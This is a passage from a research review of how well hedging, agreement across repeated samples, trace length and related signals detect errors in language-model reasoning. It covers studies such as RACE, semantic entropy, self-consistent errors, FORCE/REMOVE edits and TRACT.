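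Two features of the study may have lowered these figures. The models were told to answer concisely, which left little room to express doubt. The human raters also used a narrow definition of a hedge that excludes "likely" and "generally", which are both on Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' list. The raters agreed only moderately on this scale at first, but agreed perfectly after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

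Hedges are still much more common in traces than in answers. Sadi and colleagues and *SELFDOUBT* both tested gpt-oss-120b, which gave 80% of its wrong answers without a hedge but used at least one in about three quarters of all its traces. The comparison is rough because the questions and settings differed.

Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with essential information left out. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they had to guess what was missing, and 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers and 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

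## Repeated-sampling studies of disagreement between traces

A model can guess without hedging, but it may well guess differently when asked the same question again. Comparing samples can therefore reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in the wording of any one trace.

How much agreement is worth depends on whether wrong answers scatter. Suppose a model gets a question right with probability $p$, and two wrong samples give the same answer with probability $C$. If two independent samples agree, the chance that they are right is

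$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2\,C}.$$

For a question that the model gets right half the time, the probability that two matching answers are right is $1/(1+C)$. This is 95% if wrong answers scatter over many values, with $C=0.05$, but only 56% if they mostly fall on one value, with $C=0.8$.

Researchers compare samples at several levels:

- **Final answers.** Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, samples several traces and returns the most common answer. Others now use the share of samples that give this answer as a confidence score.
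- **Meanings.** "Paris" and "It's in Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* introduced and Farquhar and colleagues took up in *Nature* in 2024, groups answers that imply each other and computes the entropy of the groups. Ten answers in groups of six, three and one give an entropy of 0.90, and ten with the same meaning give 0.
- **Reasoning paths.** Two traces can reach the same answer through incompatible claims.
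- **Wording.** TRACT compares the vocabulary of the traces at two points.

Scores based on answers or their meanings don't use the reasoning, so they reflect the question's difficulty and can't identify a flaw in any particular trace.

### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, give an example of disagreement that comparing answers can miss. They asked a small reasoning model for the headquarters of the multinational company that Robert Smith founded. Three of four traces gave the same wrong answer, New York, but they identified the company differently, as Smith Barney, Ogilvy and "Smith & Nance".

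Their score, RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation), judges the answer that a model gives when it always picks the most likely token. It compares this main output with five samples drawn at a temperature of 1.0. An 8B model that they trained for the purpose condenses each trace to the steps that lead to its answer, and RACE then adds up four numbers:

- **Path consistency.** A classifier estimates how likely each step of the main trace is to contradict each of the sampled traces. Steps that matter more to the answer count for more.
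- **Answer uncertainty.** This is a version of semantic entropy that also takes account of how similar the answers within a group are.
- **Reasoning-answer alignment.** The 8B model reads the condensed main trace and then each sampled answer, and RACE measures how uncertain it is about the answer's tokens.
- **Coherence.** This is the share of the names in the full trace that the condensed version leaves out, which is a rough measure of wandering.

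RACE needs only text from the model it monitors, though it uses token probabilities and internal attention values from its own 8B model.

Wang and colleagues justify the sum with an identity from information theory. For reasoning $R$ and answer $A$, the joint uncertainty is $H(R,A)=H(R)+H(A)-I(R;A)$, where $I$ is the information they share. But the alignment term measures something closer to $H(A\mid R)$, which equals $H(A)-I(R;A)$. Adding answer uncertainty to it counts $H(A)$ twice, and the coherence term matches nothing in the identity. The weights are therefore chosen for convenience, not derived from the theory.

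The next table gives AUROCs on four sets of factual questions, averaged over seven reasoning models from 7B models to the full DeepSeek-R1.

| Questions | Contradictions between full traces | Answer uncertainty alone | RACE without condensing | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.605 | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.786 |
| TriviaQA | 0.615 | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| NQ-Open | 0.603 | 0.703 | 0.719 | 0.756 |
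| SQuAD | 0.554 | 0.769 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

RACE did better than answer uncertainty alone in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. The average gain was about three points on three of the question sets and about five on NQ-Open. Nearly all of the gain depends on condensing the traces. Without condensing, RACE was on average no better than answer uncertainty alone on TriviaQA and worse on SQuAD.

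Wang and colleagues also tested the four parts separately on HotpotQA with five of the models. Path consistency alone averaged 0.773, answer uncertainty 0.756 and all four parts together 0.790. Coherence averaged only 0.555, so wandering as measured here was almost uninformative.

The comparison doesn't establish that disagreement between paths is a better sign of error than disagreement between answers, because path consistency may partly measure answer disagreement. The condensing model receives the answer along with the trace and is meant to keep the steps that lead to that answer, so two condensed traces with different answers will tend to contradict each other. RACE's performance under FORCE and REMOVE, which change or delete the answer, matters for this reason. The comparison also lacks a length-only baseline, but it excludes main outputs that hit the 2,048-token limit before the reasoning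 ended, so truncation can't inflate the results as it might for TRACT.

### Errors on which every sample agrees

A model can make the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested four kinds of detector on four models with 7 to 12 or 14 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and a set of science questions called SciQ. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

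| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.461 | 0.882 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.633 | 0.819 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.625 | 0.763 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.792 | 0.925 |

The collapse of semantic entropy is close to a matter of definition. If all the samples for a wrong answer have the same meaning, their entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. Such an error can tie with a right answer but never get a higher warning score, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 if the detector uses the same samples. (Two of the eight combinations of model and question set came out slightly above 0.5, presumably because the detector drew its own samples.)

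The other rows are more informative because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't guarantee that those detectors will fail. All of them, including the probe, do worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors resemble right answers in more ways than consistency.

The practical damage depends on how common self-consistent errors are. Over all eight combinations, semantic entropy's AUROC averaged 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on the others. If a tenth of a model's errors are self-consistent, the AUROC over all errors is $0.1\times0.46+0.9\times0.88\approx0.84$. If half are, it is 0.67. Tan and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so the proportion of errors that sampling can't expose rose with model size.

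*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines agreement between samples on harder questions. In a graduate course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from the GPT-4.1 models at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 265,000 samples. Agreement correlated positively with the majority answer being right for every model and prompt, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

The next table covers GPQA-Diamond. The last column, calculated from Ding's figures, is the share of wrong majority answers that had at least 80% agreement.

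| Model and prompt | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on these | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 39% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason | 59% | 28% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 71% |

The largest model gave the most consistent answers across samples, but it was no more accurate than the mini model on the same questions. About seven in ten of its errors would pass a filter that accepts answers with at least 80% agreement. Only one row comes from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and that row has the lowest error rate among high-agreement answers, so these results don't justify applying the 48% figure to models that reason at length.

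Some of the agreement also reflected the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, the mini model's majority answer kept the same content across the orderings for only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. Both models chose option D less often than they should have, whatever it contained. A model can therefore appear confident in an answer because it tends to pick certain letters. A few questions may also have faulty answer keys, which would make some right answers count as confident errors.

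### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model could expose self-consistent errors if they were specific to one model, and Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a probe of a second model's activations also improved detection in nearly all their tests.

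Ding's results are less encouraging. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA-Diamond questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those 14. About five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model picked each wrong option. This is consistent with the 9.6% figure, which also counts questions that the second model answered correctly. A second model helps when it answers correctly, but when both are wrong, their agreement may only reflect a shared misconception.

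The same problem appears in newer models that make few errors. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) summarises a study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning, 60% of the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8. The two models also shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

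### When a vote lowers accuracy

Voting among samples raises accuracy when the right answer is the most common one and lowers it otherwise. Suppose a model gives the right answer 25% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote among 64 samples is then right only about 1% of the time. If the two percentages are swapped, voting raises accuracy from 50% to about 99%.

Bahuguna measured how often each case occurs by drawing 64 samples for every GPQA-Diamond question. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses.

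The 56.6% mostly reflects Qwen's low accuracy. The vote is right on 37% of questions and wrong on the other 63%, and voting lowers the chance of a right answer on nearly all of the wrongly answered questions where the right answer appears at all. A model that gets most questions right would have a much lower figure.

More troubling, agreement did little to identify wrong majority votes. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half agreed. For Llama, the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, so the majority was no more likely to be right when agreement was high. But Llama was barely above the 25% it would get by guessing, so it had little knowledge for agreement to reflect.

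Bahuguna also looked at token probabilities and found no less certainty in samples whose answers differed from the majority. In such samples from Qwen, the chosen option typically had hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next one. Right answers had large margins more often than wrong ones across all questions, but not among samples for the same question. The trace seems to have already determined the answer, as Althoubi also suggests, so answers must vary between samples because the model happened to write different traces.

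The trace itself may still contain a usable signal. Bahuguna cites a study by Iwase and colleagues that cut traces short and had reasoning models finish them again. The models reached a trace's original answer again more often when the trace was right, with within-question AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.80. Unlike majority voting, this measure can in principle favour a right trace when the majority answer is wrong.

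### The same model with reasoning on and off

Althoubi's two Qwen3 models, which have the same weights in both modes, show what switching reasoning on does to a model's errors. For each question, the study calculates the probability that two different wrong samples give the same answer, which it calls the collision index. With $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the answer $a$,

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

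If six wrong samples split 4, 1 and 1 across three answers, the index is $(4\times3)/(6\times5)=0.4$. It would be 1 if all six agreed and 0 if all six differed.

| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
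| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons. They were also far from random on the multiple-choice benchmarks. An even spread over the wrong options would give an index of about 0.33 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.11 for ten-option questions on MMLU-Pro.

Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so the difference could arise because the two settings get different questions wrong. To check this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions the model got wrong at least twice in each setting. The index was higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, though most of these differences are too uncertain to be convincing on their own, and the comparisons come from only two models. A preference for certain option letters can't easily explain the difference either, because the weights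 and the options are the same in both settings.

Althoubi concludes that reasoning concentrates errors, but it may do so just by removing the scattered ones. Suppose that without reasoning, one of eight samples is right, four share a wrong answer and the other three each give a different wrong answer. The index is $12/42\approx0.29$. If reasoning corrects only those three, the index rises to 1 although no sample has moved to the shared wrong answer. Restricting the comparison to the same questions doesn't rule this out. Either way, the remaining errors are the ones on which samples agree, which are the hardest to detect with a disagreement score.

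Reasoning also leaves fewer questions where voting could pick a wrong answer. Althoubi counts questions on which fewer than half of the usable samples are right. On average, these made up 36.9% of questions with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. The share fell in all ten comparisons, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.5. The count includes questions that no sample got right, where voting can't help.

The two effects work against each other. On MATH-500, moving from one sample to a vote among eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the other four. But the reasoning models had less room to improve, and both groups gained a quarter of the available improvement. When at least one sample was right but most were wrong, the vote still found the right answer in 9.8% of cases for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. Concentrated errors would produce this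 difference, but there were too few such cases to be confident.

### Weighting the votes

Althoubi tried to improve on a plain vote by giving more weight to confident samples. The weights came from six signals, including length, hedging and token probability, or from a fitted combination of all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Only five reached the usual 5% threshold before correction, while chance alone would produce about 14.

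The weighted and plain votes had the same outcome in 98.5% of decisions, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Weighting raised scores by an average of 0.15 points on MATH-500 and 0.61 on AIME. Because the votes differed so rarely, each test had little power, and the results don't exclude a small benefit.

This is compatible with the 46% reduction in samples that Taubenfeld and colleagues got from a weighted vote. Accuracy rises slowly once there are several samples, so even a tiny gain in accuracy may equal the gain from many extra samples. Weighting may therefore reduce the number of samples needed without making the final vote noticeably more accurate.

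Agreement was still the strongest single signal in Althoubi's study, with AUROCs between 0.845 and 0.898 for the eight models over all five benchmarks. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500 taken together, its AUROC fell with reasoning on, from 0.869 to 0.805 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.893 to 0.830 for Qwen3-32B. This fits the higher collision index, though the difference didn't appear on every benchmark.

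### Traces that share a false premise

The voting studies compare answers, but TRACT assumes that the text of faulty traces diverges too. In *HIVE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a result that suggests the opposite. They gave models an image or a text with a caption that was either faithful or contained invented details, and asked for a yes-or-no answer with step-by-step reasoning. They used an embedding model to compare the reasoning across samples.

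The average similarity between samples was about 0.97 with both kinds of caption, with no significant difference between them. Within a trace built on an invented caption, the steps became steadily more similar to the final step. By these measures, the invented details did not make the samples vary more or the reasoning wander.

This is weaker evidence against TRACT's assumption than it appears. "Hallucinated" describes the caption, not the answer, and invented captions often made the answers more accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying plant diseases rose from 62.7% to 77.4%. He and colleagues didn't compare the similarity of right and wrong traces. Their prompts also asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the steps explained a decision already made and were likely to converge. A similarity of 0.97 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two traces about different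 leaves would be.

The study does illustrate how comparing samples can fail to reveal an error. If all the samples start from material that contains a mistake, each can reason from it smoothly and reach the same conclusion. A misleading question or a false belief from training could have the same effect.

### Ten samples or one

Extra samples take a lot of compute when the traces are long. In Althoubi's study, the two Qwen3 models used an average of 6,324 tokens per question with reasoning on and 1,405 with it off. Ten samples with reasoning on would take about 63,000 tokens per question.

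Running samples in parallel reduces the delay but not the amount of computation. Wang and colleagues report that RACE took 46.2 seconds, compared with 30.9 for a single response from an 8B model. The model still had to write six responses, and a user who pays by the token would pay for all of them.

How much repeated sampling helps depends on what it is compared with. On MATH-500, agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of 0.918 to 0.956 in Althoubi's four Qwen3 settings, while length, which needs only one trace, had 0.838 to 0.868. On the other four benchmarks, agreement had 0.805 to 0.893 and length had 0.727 to 0.754. Agreement is clearly better, but length provides much of the same benefit without extra samples. In *SELFDOUBT*, a single trace and the model's stated confidence did better than disagreement among ten answers.

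For accuracy, letting a model reason can be a better use of tokens than voting. Qwen3-8B answered 94.8% of MATH-500 problems correctly with one reasoned trace, which averaged about 5,250 tokens. A vote among eight traces with reasoning off got 89.4% right and used about 9,600 tokens.

Stopping once the answers agree can reduce the number of samples needed. In Ding's simulation, it cut the average from 50 samples to 19.8 with the same error rate. Bahuguna accepted an answer when at least six of eight samples agreed and otherwise took a vote among 64. This used 63% of the samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of always using 64. Neither rule catches a wrong answer that the samples agree on. Stopping early also wouldn't suit TRACT, because ScMax tends to rise with the number of samples, so its values wouldn't be comparable between questions with different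 numbers of samples.

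## Experiments that alter the question or the trace

Most of the studies so far only observed models, so a third factor, such as question difficulty, could explain the links they found between signs and errors. Experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed can rule out such explanations. Feng and colleagues tried to do this by deleting failed branches.

Researchers can test the model by altering a question to cause errors, then checking whether those errors leave signs in the text. Editing a finished trace tests only the detector, because the model has already answered and only the detector's score can change.

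### Replacing or deleting the answer

Zollicoffer and colleagues edited finished traces in two ways to find out whether detectors depend on the answer instead of the reasoning. FORCE replaces the final answer with the true one and gives every answer line the same format. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer. Here is an invented trace for the question of how many pens there are in 4 boxes of 6 plus 3 loose ones (27):

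| | Original trace | After FORCE | After REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4 boxes with 6 pens each make 4 + 6 = 10 pens. | same | same |
| Step 2 | The 3 loose pens bring the total to 13. | same | same |
| Last line | Final Answer: 13 | Final Answer: 27 | deleted |

The trace counts as wrong in all three columns because the faulty reasoning remains. A detector that relies on the reasoning should therefore separate right traces from wrong ones about as well after the edits as before.

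Many detectors didn't behave this way. On GPQA-Diamond with Gemma-3-27B, RACE had an AUROC of 0.243 under FORCE and 0.590 under REMOVE. Semantic entropy's AUROC was exactly 0.500 under FORCE for every model and benchmark, but 0.797 under REMOVE on MATH-500 with Nemotron. Zollicoffer and colleagues conclude that such detectors respond more to the format or availability of the answer than to the reasoning.

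The next table gives the average gap between a detector's AUROC under FORCE and under REMOVE, calculated from the paper's results for five models. (For detectors other than TRACT, the paper shows the AUROCs on unedited traces only as points in a chart.)

| Detector | All four benchmarks | Without CausalT5K |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.118 | 0.148 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | 0.102 | 0.101 |
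| Semantic entropy | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| Exact repetition of answers | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Word-by-word similarity (BERTScore) | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Absence of contradictions | 0.032 | 0.009 |
| TRACT | 0.013 | 0.017 |

TRACT was the most stable overall, but three other detectors were about as stable or more so on the three benchmarks other than CausalT5K.

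### What the two tests prove

Semantic entropy scored 0.500 because all ten answers to every question are identical after FORCE. A score that compares answers therefore gives every question the same value, and every pair ties. Exact repetition also scored 0.500 in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. These results confirm that both scores compare answers, which was already clear from how they work.

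Semantic entropy's 0.797 under REMOVE is harder to interpret. It was the highest value of any detector in that combination, where TRACT had 0.627. Perhaps the remaining text still revealed the answer, as step 2 does in the example about pens. But the derivations may also have differed more in meaning when the model was wrong, which would be the kind of evidence about reasoning that the tests are meant to find. The paper doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

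RACE's score of 0.243 is well below 0.5, so it still separated right traces from wrong ones, but in reverse. With the same model on the object-swapping task, it scored 0.762 under FORCE. The paper doesn't explain why the direction changes. FORCE also gives RACE an unnatural input, because RACE uses the answer to decide which steps of a trace to keep, but the forced answer doesn't belong to a wrong trace.

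That mismatch could also make a detector look better than it is. In the example, the reasoning reaches 13 but the answer line gives 27. A detector that only checked whether the two agree would do very well under FORCE, because FORCE adds the contradiction only to wrong traces. It could be useless on unedited traces, where wrong answers usually follow from wrong reasoning.

TRACT is stable mostly by design, because it deletes answer lines before it computes anything. Still, its AUROC on MATH-500 for gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.813 on unedited traces to 0.693 under FORCE and 0.697 under REMOVE. For Nemotron, it fell from 0.764 to 0.671 under FORCE and 0.627 under REMOVE. Part of the original AUROC must have come from text that the edits changed, possibly because TRACT's list of set phrases misses some answer lines.

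A score based only on trace length would also pass both tests, since changing one short line hardly alters the length. So would a score that ignores the trace and rates the difficulty of the question. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient. The important result is how well a score still works after the answers are removed. TRACT's AUROC then ranged from 0.446 to 0.841 over the two edits, and even a high value could reflect length or difficulty.

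They also revealed traces to the detectors one step at a time and recorded how much each step changed the score. The scores from exact repetition and RACE changed most when the answer appeared, while several others changed during the early steps and then levelled off. TRACT's score changed more evenly across the steps. But a step can change a score without making it more accurate, and TRACT deletes the answer line, so that line can hardly affect its score.

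A more direct test would do the opposite of FORCE: put an error into a sound derivation, leave the answer and length unchanged, and check whether the warning gets stronger. TRACT would probably fail this test because changing 4 × 6 to 4 + 6, for example, affects none of its eleven features.

### Adding text that changes nothing

*U-Space* reports an experiment that alters the body of the trace, though not its logic. Gemma 4 first answered 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, without reasoning. The researchers then inserted a reasoning trace before each answer and left the answer unchanged. The trace contained only counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) and ran up to 20,000 tokens. At each length, they checked that the model would still most likely give the same answer.

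Scores that sum uncertainty over tokens rose steadily, because each number in the count added a little. Scores that average uncertainty drifted towards the low value for counting, which is very predictable text. A score based only on the first token of the response stayed nearly constant. The same padding could therefore make an answer look riskier or safer, depending on how the score combines tokens.

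These scores use token probabilities, but text-only scores have the same problem. Suppose a trace has 10 hedges in 1,000 words and someone adds 4,000 words of meaningless counting. The trace is now five times as long, which makes the answer look worse, but its hedge density has fallen from 1% to 0.2%, which makes the answer look better. A score based on the number of hedges would not change, because there are still 10.

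Models don't normally pad their reasoning by counting, so the experiment doesn't show how much natural differences in length distort a score. To measure this, *U-Space* sorted natural responses into ten groups of similar length and computed the AUROC within each. The AUROC of length fell from 0.686 to 0.524, as it must when lengths barely differ. For the three models, the number of distinct doubt words in the trace had an AUROC of 0.559 to 0.634 over all responses and 0.521 to 0.586 within the groups. When the number of distinct certainty words was subtracted, the score tended to be higher for correct traces than for wrong ones, so wrong traces also contained more distinct certainty words.

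The researchers also shifted a model's activations in directions associated with uncertainty, which made its output hesitant and less confident even on simple questions. Hesitant wording can therefore appear when a question isn't hard, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Asking a model to reason first

Asking for step-by-step reasoning is itself an alteration, and it affects detectors as well as accuracy. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, compared the same models with and without such a prompt. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, they tested how well the probabilities of the answer options separated right answers from wrong ones:

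| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | AUROC, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 0.782 → 0.702 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% → 72.4% | 0.731 → 0.683 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 0.718 → 0.642 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 0.860 → 0.774 |
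| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 0.798 → 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 0.800 → 0.761 |

Accuracy rose and AUROC fell in every row. The models also became much more certain of their chosen options, including wrong ones.

Some of the fall in AUROC may come from a change in the kind of errors that remain. Reasoning cut Llama's error rate on ARC-Challenge from 9.5% to 2.3%, presumably by correcting the easiest errors. If those were also the easiest to detect, AUROC would fall even if the detector worked just as well as before on each remaining error. Comparing only questions that the model gets wrong in both conditions would help separate this effect from a decline in the detector's performance.

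The main experiment covered eight detectors, four models, four sets of questions and articles, three reasoning prompts and two ways of deciding whether an answer was wrong. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations (57%). About half would fall by chance if the prompts made no difference. Reasoning therefore weakened these detectors less consistently than the multiple-choice results suggest.

AUROC fell more often for some detectors than for others. It fell in 68 of 96 combinations for a version of SelfCheckGPT that asks a language model whether the samples support the answer, and in 64 for a score based on token probabilities. It fell in 56 for a version of SelfCheckGPT that looks for contradictions between samples, and in 48 for a detector that compares the samples' activations. Cheng and colleagues conclude that comparing samples is more robust and that self-evaluation is affected most.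 But the model's stated confidence, which they count as self-evaluation, doesn't fit this conclusion well. Its AUROC fell in only 42 of 96 combinations, the number left when the 398 falls for the seven detectors they list separately are subtracted from the total of 440.

Stated confidence can still be badly wrong in individual cases. When asked about Walter Matthau's first film, a model that reasoned before answering justified a wrong answer by appealing to "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Further samples occasionally named the right film, so comparing them revealed uncertainty that was missing from the model's own rating.

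### A red herring in an economics exam

A researcher can also cause errors by changing the question. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and a second version of each, with an added passage that looks relevant but doesn't change the right answer or the way to reach it. The passages add a median of 37 words to problems with a median length of 226 words.

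Each version came with and without a request for a full explanation, so every problem had four prompts. All 38 models answered each prompt five times at temperature zero, which produced 45,402 usable responses. Random assignment wasn't needed because each model was compared with itself on each problem.

The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average (standard error 2.7), and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. A language model graded the responses, and a second one agreed with 97.6% of its marks on a subsample. These are the results when the prompt asked for an explanation:

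| Measure | Without red herring | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the reference solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Response contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Consistency over five attempts (maximum 1) | 0.878 | 0.869 |

The models made many more errors, but their explanations were almost as coherent as before. The number of tokens didn't change significantly either. Akimitsu concludes that nothing in the response shows that it is wrong, so detecting the error requires something outside the response.

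That conclusion is too strong, because averaging over all responses shrinks any sign that appears only in the affected ones. Suppose the red herring turned 13% of responses from right to wrong and left the rest unchanged. The average fall of 1.3 points in coherence would then be a fall of about 10 points within that 13%, or as much as 22 given the standard error of 0.8 points. Similarly, if the newly wrong responses were a third longer than they would otherwise have been, the average length would rise by only about 4%, which the study can't rule out. The study does show that the red herring didn't make responses much longer or much less coherent in general.

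The results also describe explanations more than traces, because many of the models reason in a hidden channel and the grader saw only the visible response. A hidden trace may well have wandered before the model wrote a clear explanation of its conclusion. GPT-5.5 often returned only an answer, even when the prompt asked for an explanation.

The consistency figure combines opposite effects. The red herring lowered consistency by 0.015 for the 17 models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 for the five that have no reasoning mode. The second group thus repeated wrong answers more faithfully, which would make them look more reliable to a score based on agreement. Both effects are small, though, and a temperature of zero leaves little variation to measure in models that obey the setting. (OpenAI's reasoning models ignore it.)

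The models' difficulty ratings gave no warning of the damage. In a separate test, they rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07). The study did not test versions with an equally long but obviously irrelevant passage, so some of the damage may come from extra text of any kind.

### When a longer trace is a repair

*PHRBENCH* (2026) gives models false statements rather than red herrings, which are true but useless. To each of 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, it adds either a true statement or one with a single error. For example, when the question asks which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point, the false statement claims that branching strengthens the forces between molecules. The 18 models gave ten responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7.

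False statements lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points compared with true ones, and GPT-5.2 lost the most, falling from 61.6% to 44.7%. But response length barely changed on average, at 168 tokens with true statements and 167 with false ones. Phrases that introduce an alternative line of thought became slightly rarer with false statements, falling from 2.08 to 1.97 per 100 words.

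The averages combine very different responses, which *PHRBENCH* sorts by whether the model accepts the false statement, works around it or corrects it. GLM-4-9B corrected the statement in 2.0% of its responses, the lowest share, and the largest Qwen3 model did so in 39.1%, the highest. The Qwen3 model corrected the statement and also reached the right answer in 24.9% of its responses, so about a third of its corrections still ended in a wrong answer.

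In the four models that the study examined more closely, responses that corrected the false statement were about 30 words longer than those that accepted it, and they showed more revision. To measure revision, the study ran each response through a separate model and counted how often that model's next-token predictions shifted sharply from one step to the next. This share was 0.63 for responses that corrected the statement and reached the right answer, and 0.18 for all others. The measure needs only text from the model under test, but it isn't a text-only score because it uses the separate model's token probabilities.

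A score that penalizes length or changes of direction would therefore tend to flag some of the best responses and pass those that accepted the error and continued smoothly. Whether revision is a good sign depends on whether there was an error to correct. This may be why Claude 3.7 was an exception in Feng and colleagues' mathematics results, where its correct traces contained more checking.

The experiment controlled the false statements but not the revision, so it doesn't prove that revising helps. Some errors are easier to notice than others, and a noticeable error could lead to both a longer response and a right answer. The study's data support this explanation, since a predictor that used only features of the prompt identified successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.847.

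### Which signs survive, and which errors leave none

Of the signs in a single trace, abandoned attempts have the best experimental support, despite the limits of Feng and colleagues' deletion test. Disagreement between samples remained a comparatively reliable sign when models reasoned before answering. A trace's length is easy to change without changing the answer, so length can only be a symptom of unreliable reasoning. None of these experiments tested whether adding or removing hedges, or evening out the steps, changes the model's answer.

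Errors that follow smoothly from a misleading premise are the most likely to leave no sign, either in one trace or across samples. When the suspect material is in the prompt, a user can ask the question again without it and compare the answers to see whether it made a difference. Editing the prompt can't remove a false belief the model learned in training, so the user needs an independent source to expose it.

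## Tests on other models and other benchmarks

People who use one of these scores will usually apply it to a different model and different questions from those in the study that proposed it. Researchers can test for this in two ways. They can run a fixed score on many models and benchmarks to see how widely it works. They can also fit something on one model or benchmark, such as weights, a word list or a threshold, and apply it unchanged to another. The second test is harder and closer to real use, because users rarely know which answers are wrong and so can't refit the score themselves.

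Zollicoffer and colleagues ran the easier test on TRACT, using the same formulas and signs for every model and benchmark and calculating a separate AUROC for each combination. Separate AUROCs can't show whether one threshold would work for every combination, and TRACT's rescaling probably means that none would. If TRACT rescales its features over one model's answers to one benchmark, a score near zero means only that an answer is typical for that model on that benchmark, whether the model gets 5% or 60% of the questions wrong. A threshold that flags a tenth of the answers on one benchmark would then flag very roughly a tenth on another.

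### TRACT on five models

The table gives TRACT's AUROC on unedited traces for all 20 combinations. The averages are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Object tracking | Causal questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-30B | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.841 | 0.754 | 0.784 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.830 | 0.754 | 0.770 | 0.630 | 0.746 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.813 | 0.808 | 0.536 | 0.703 | 0.715 |
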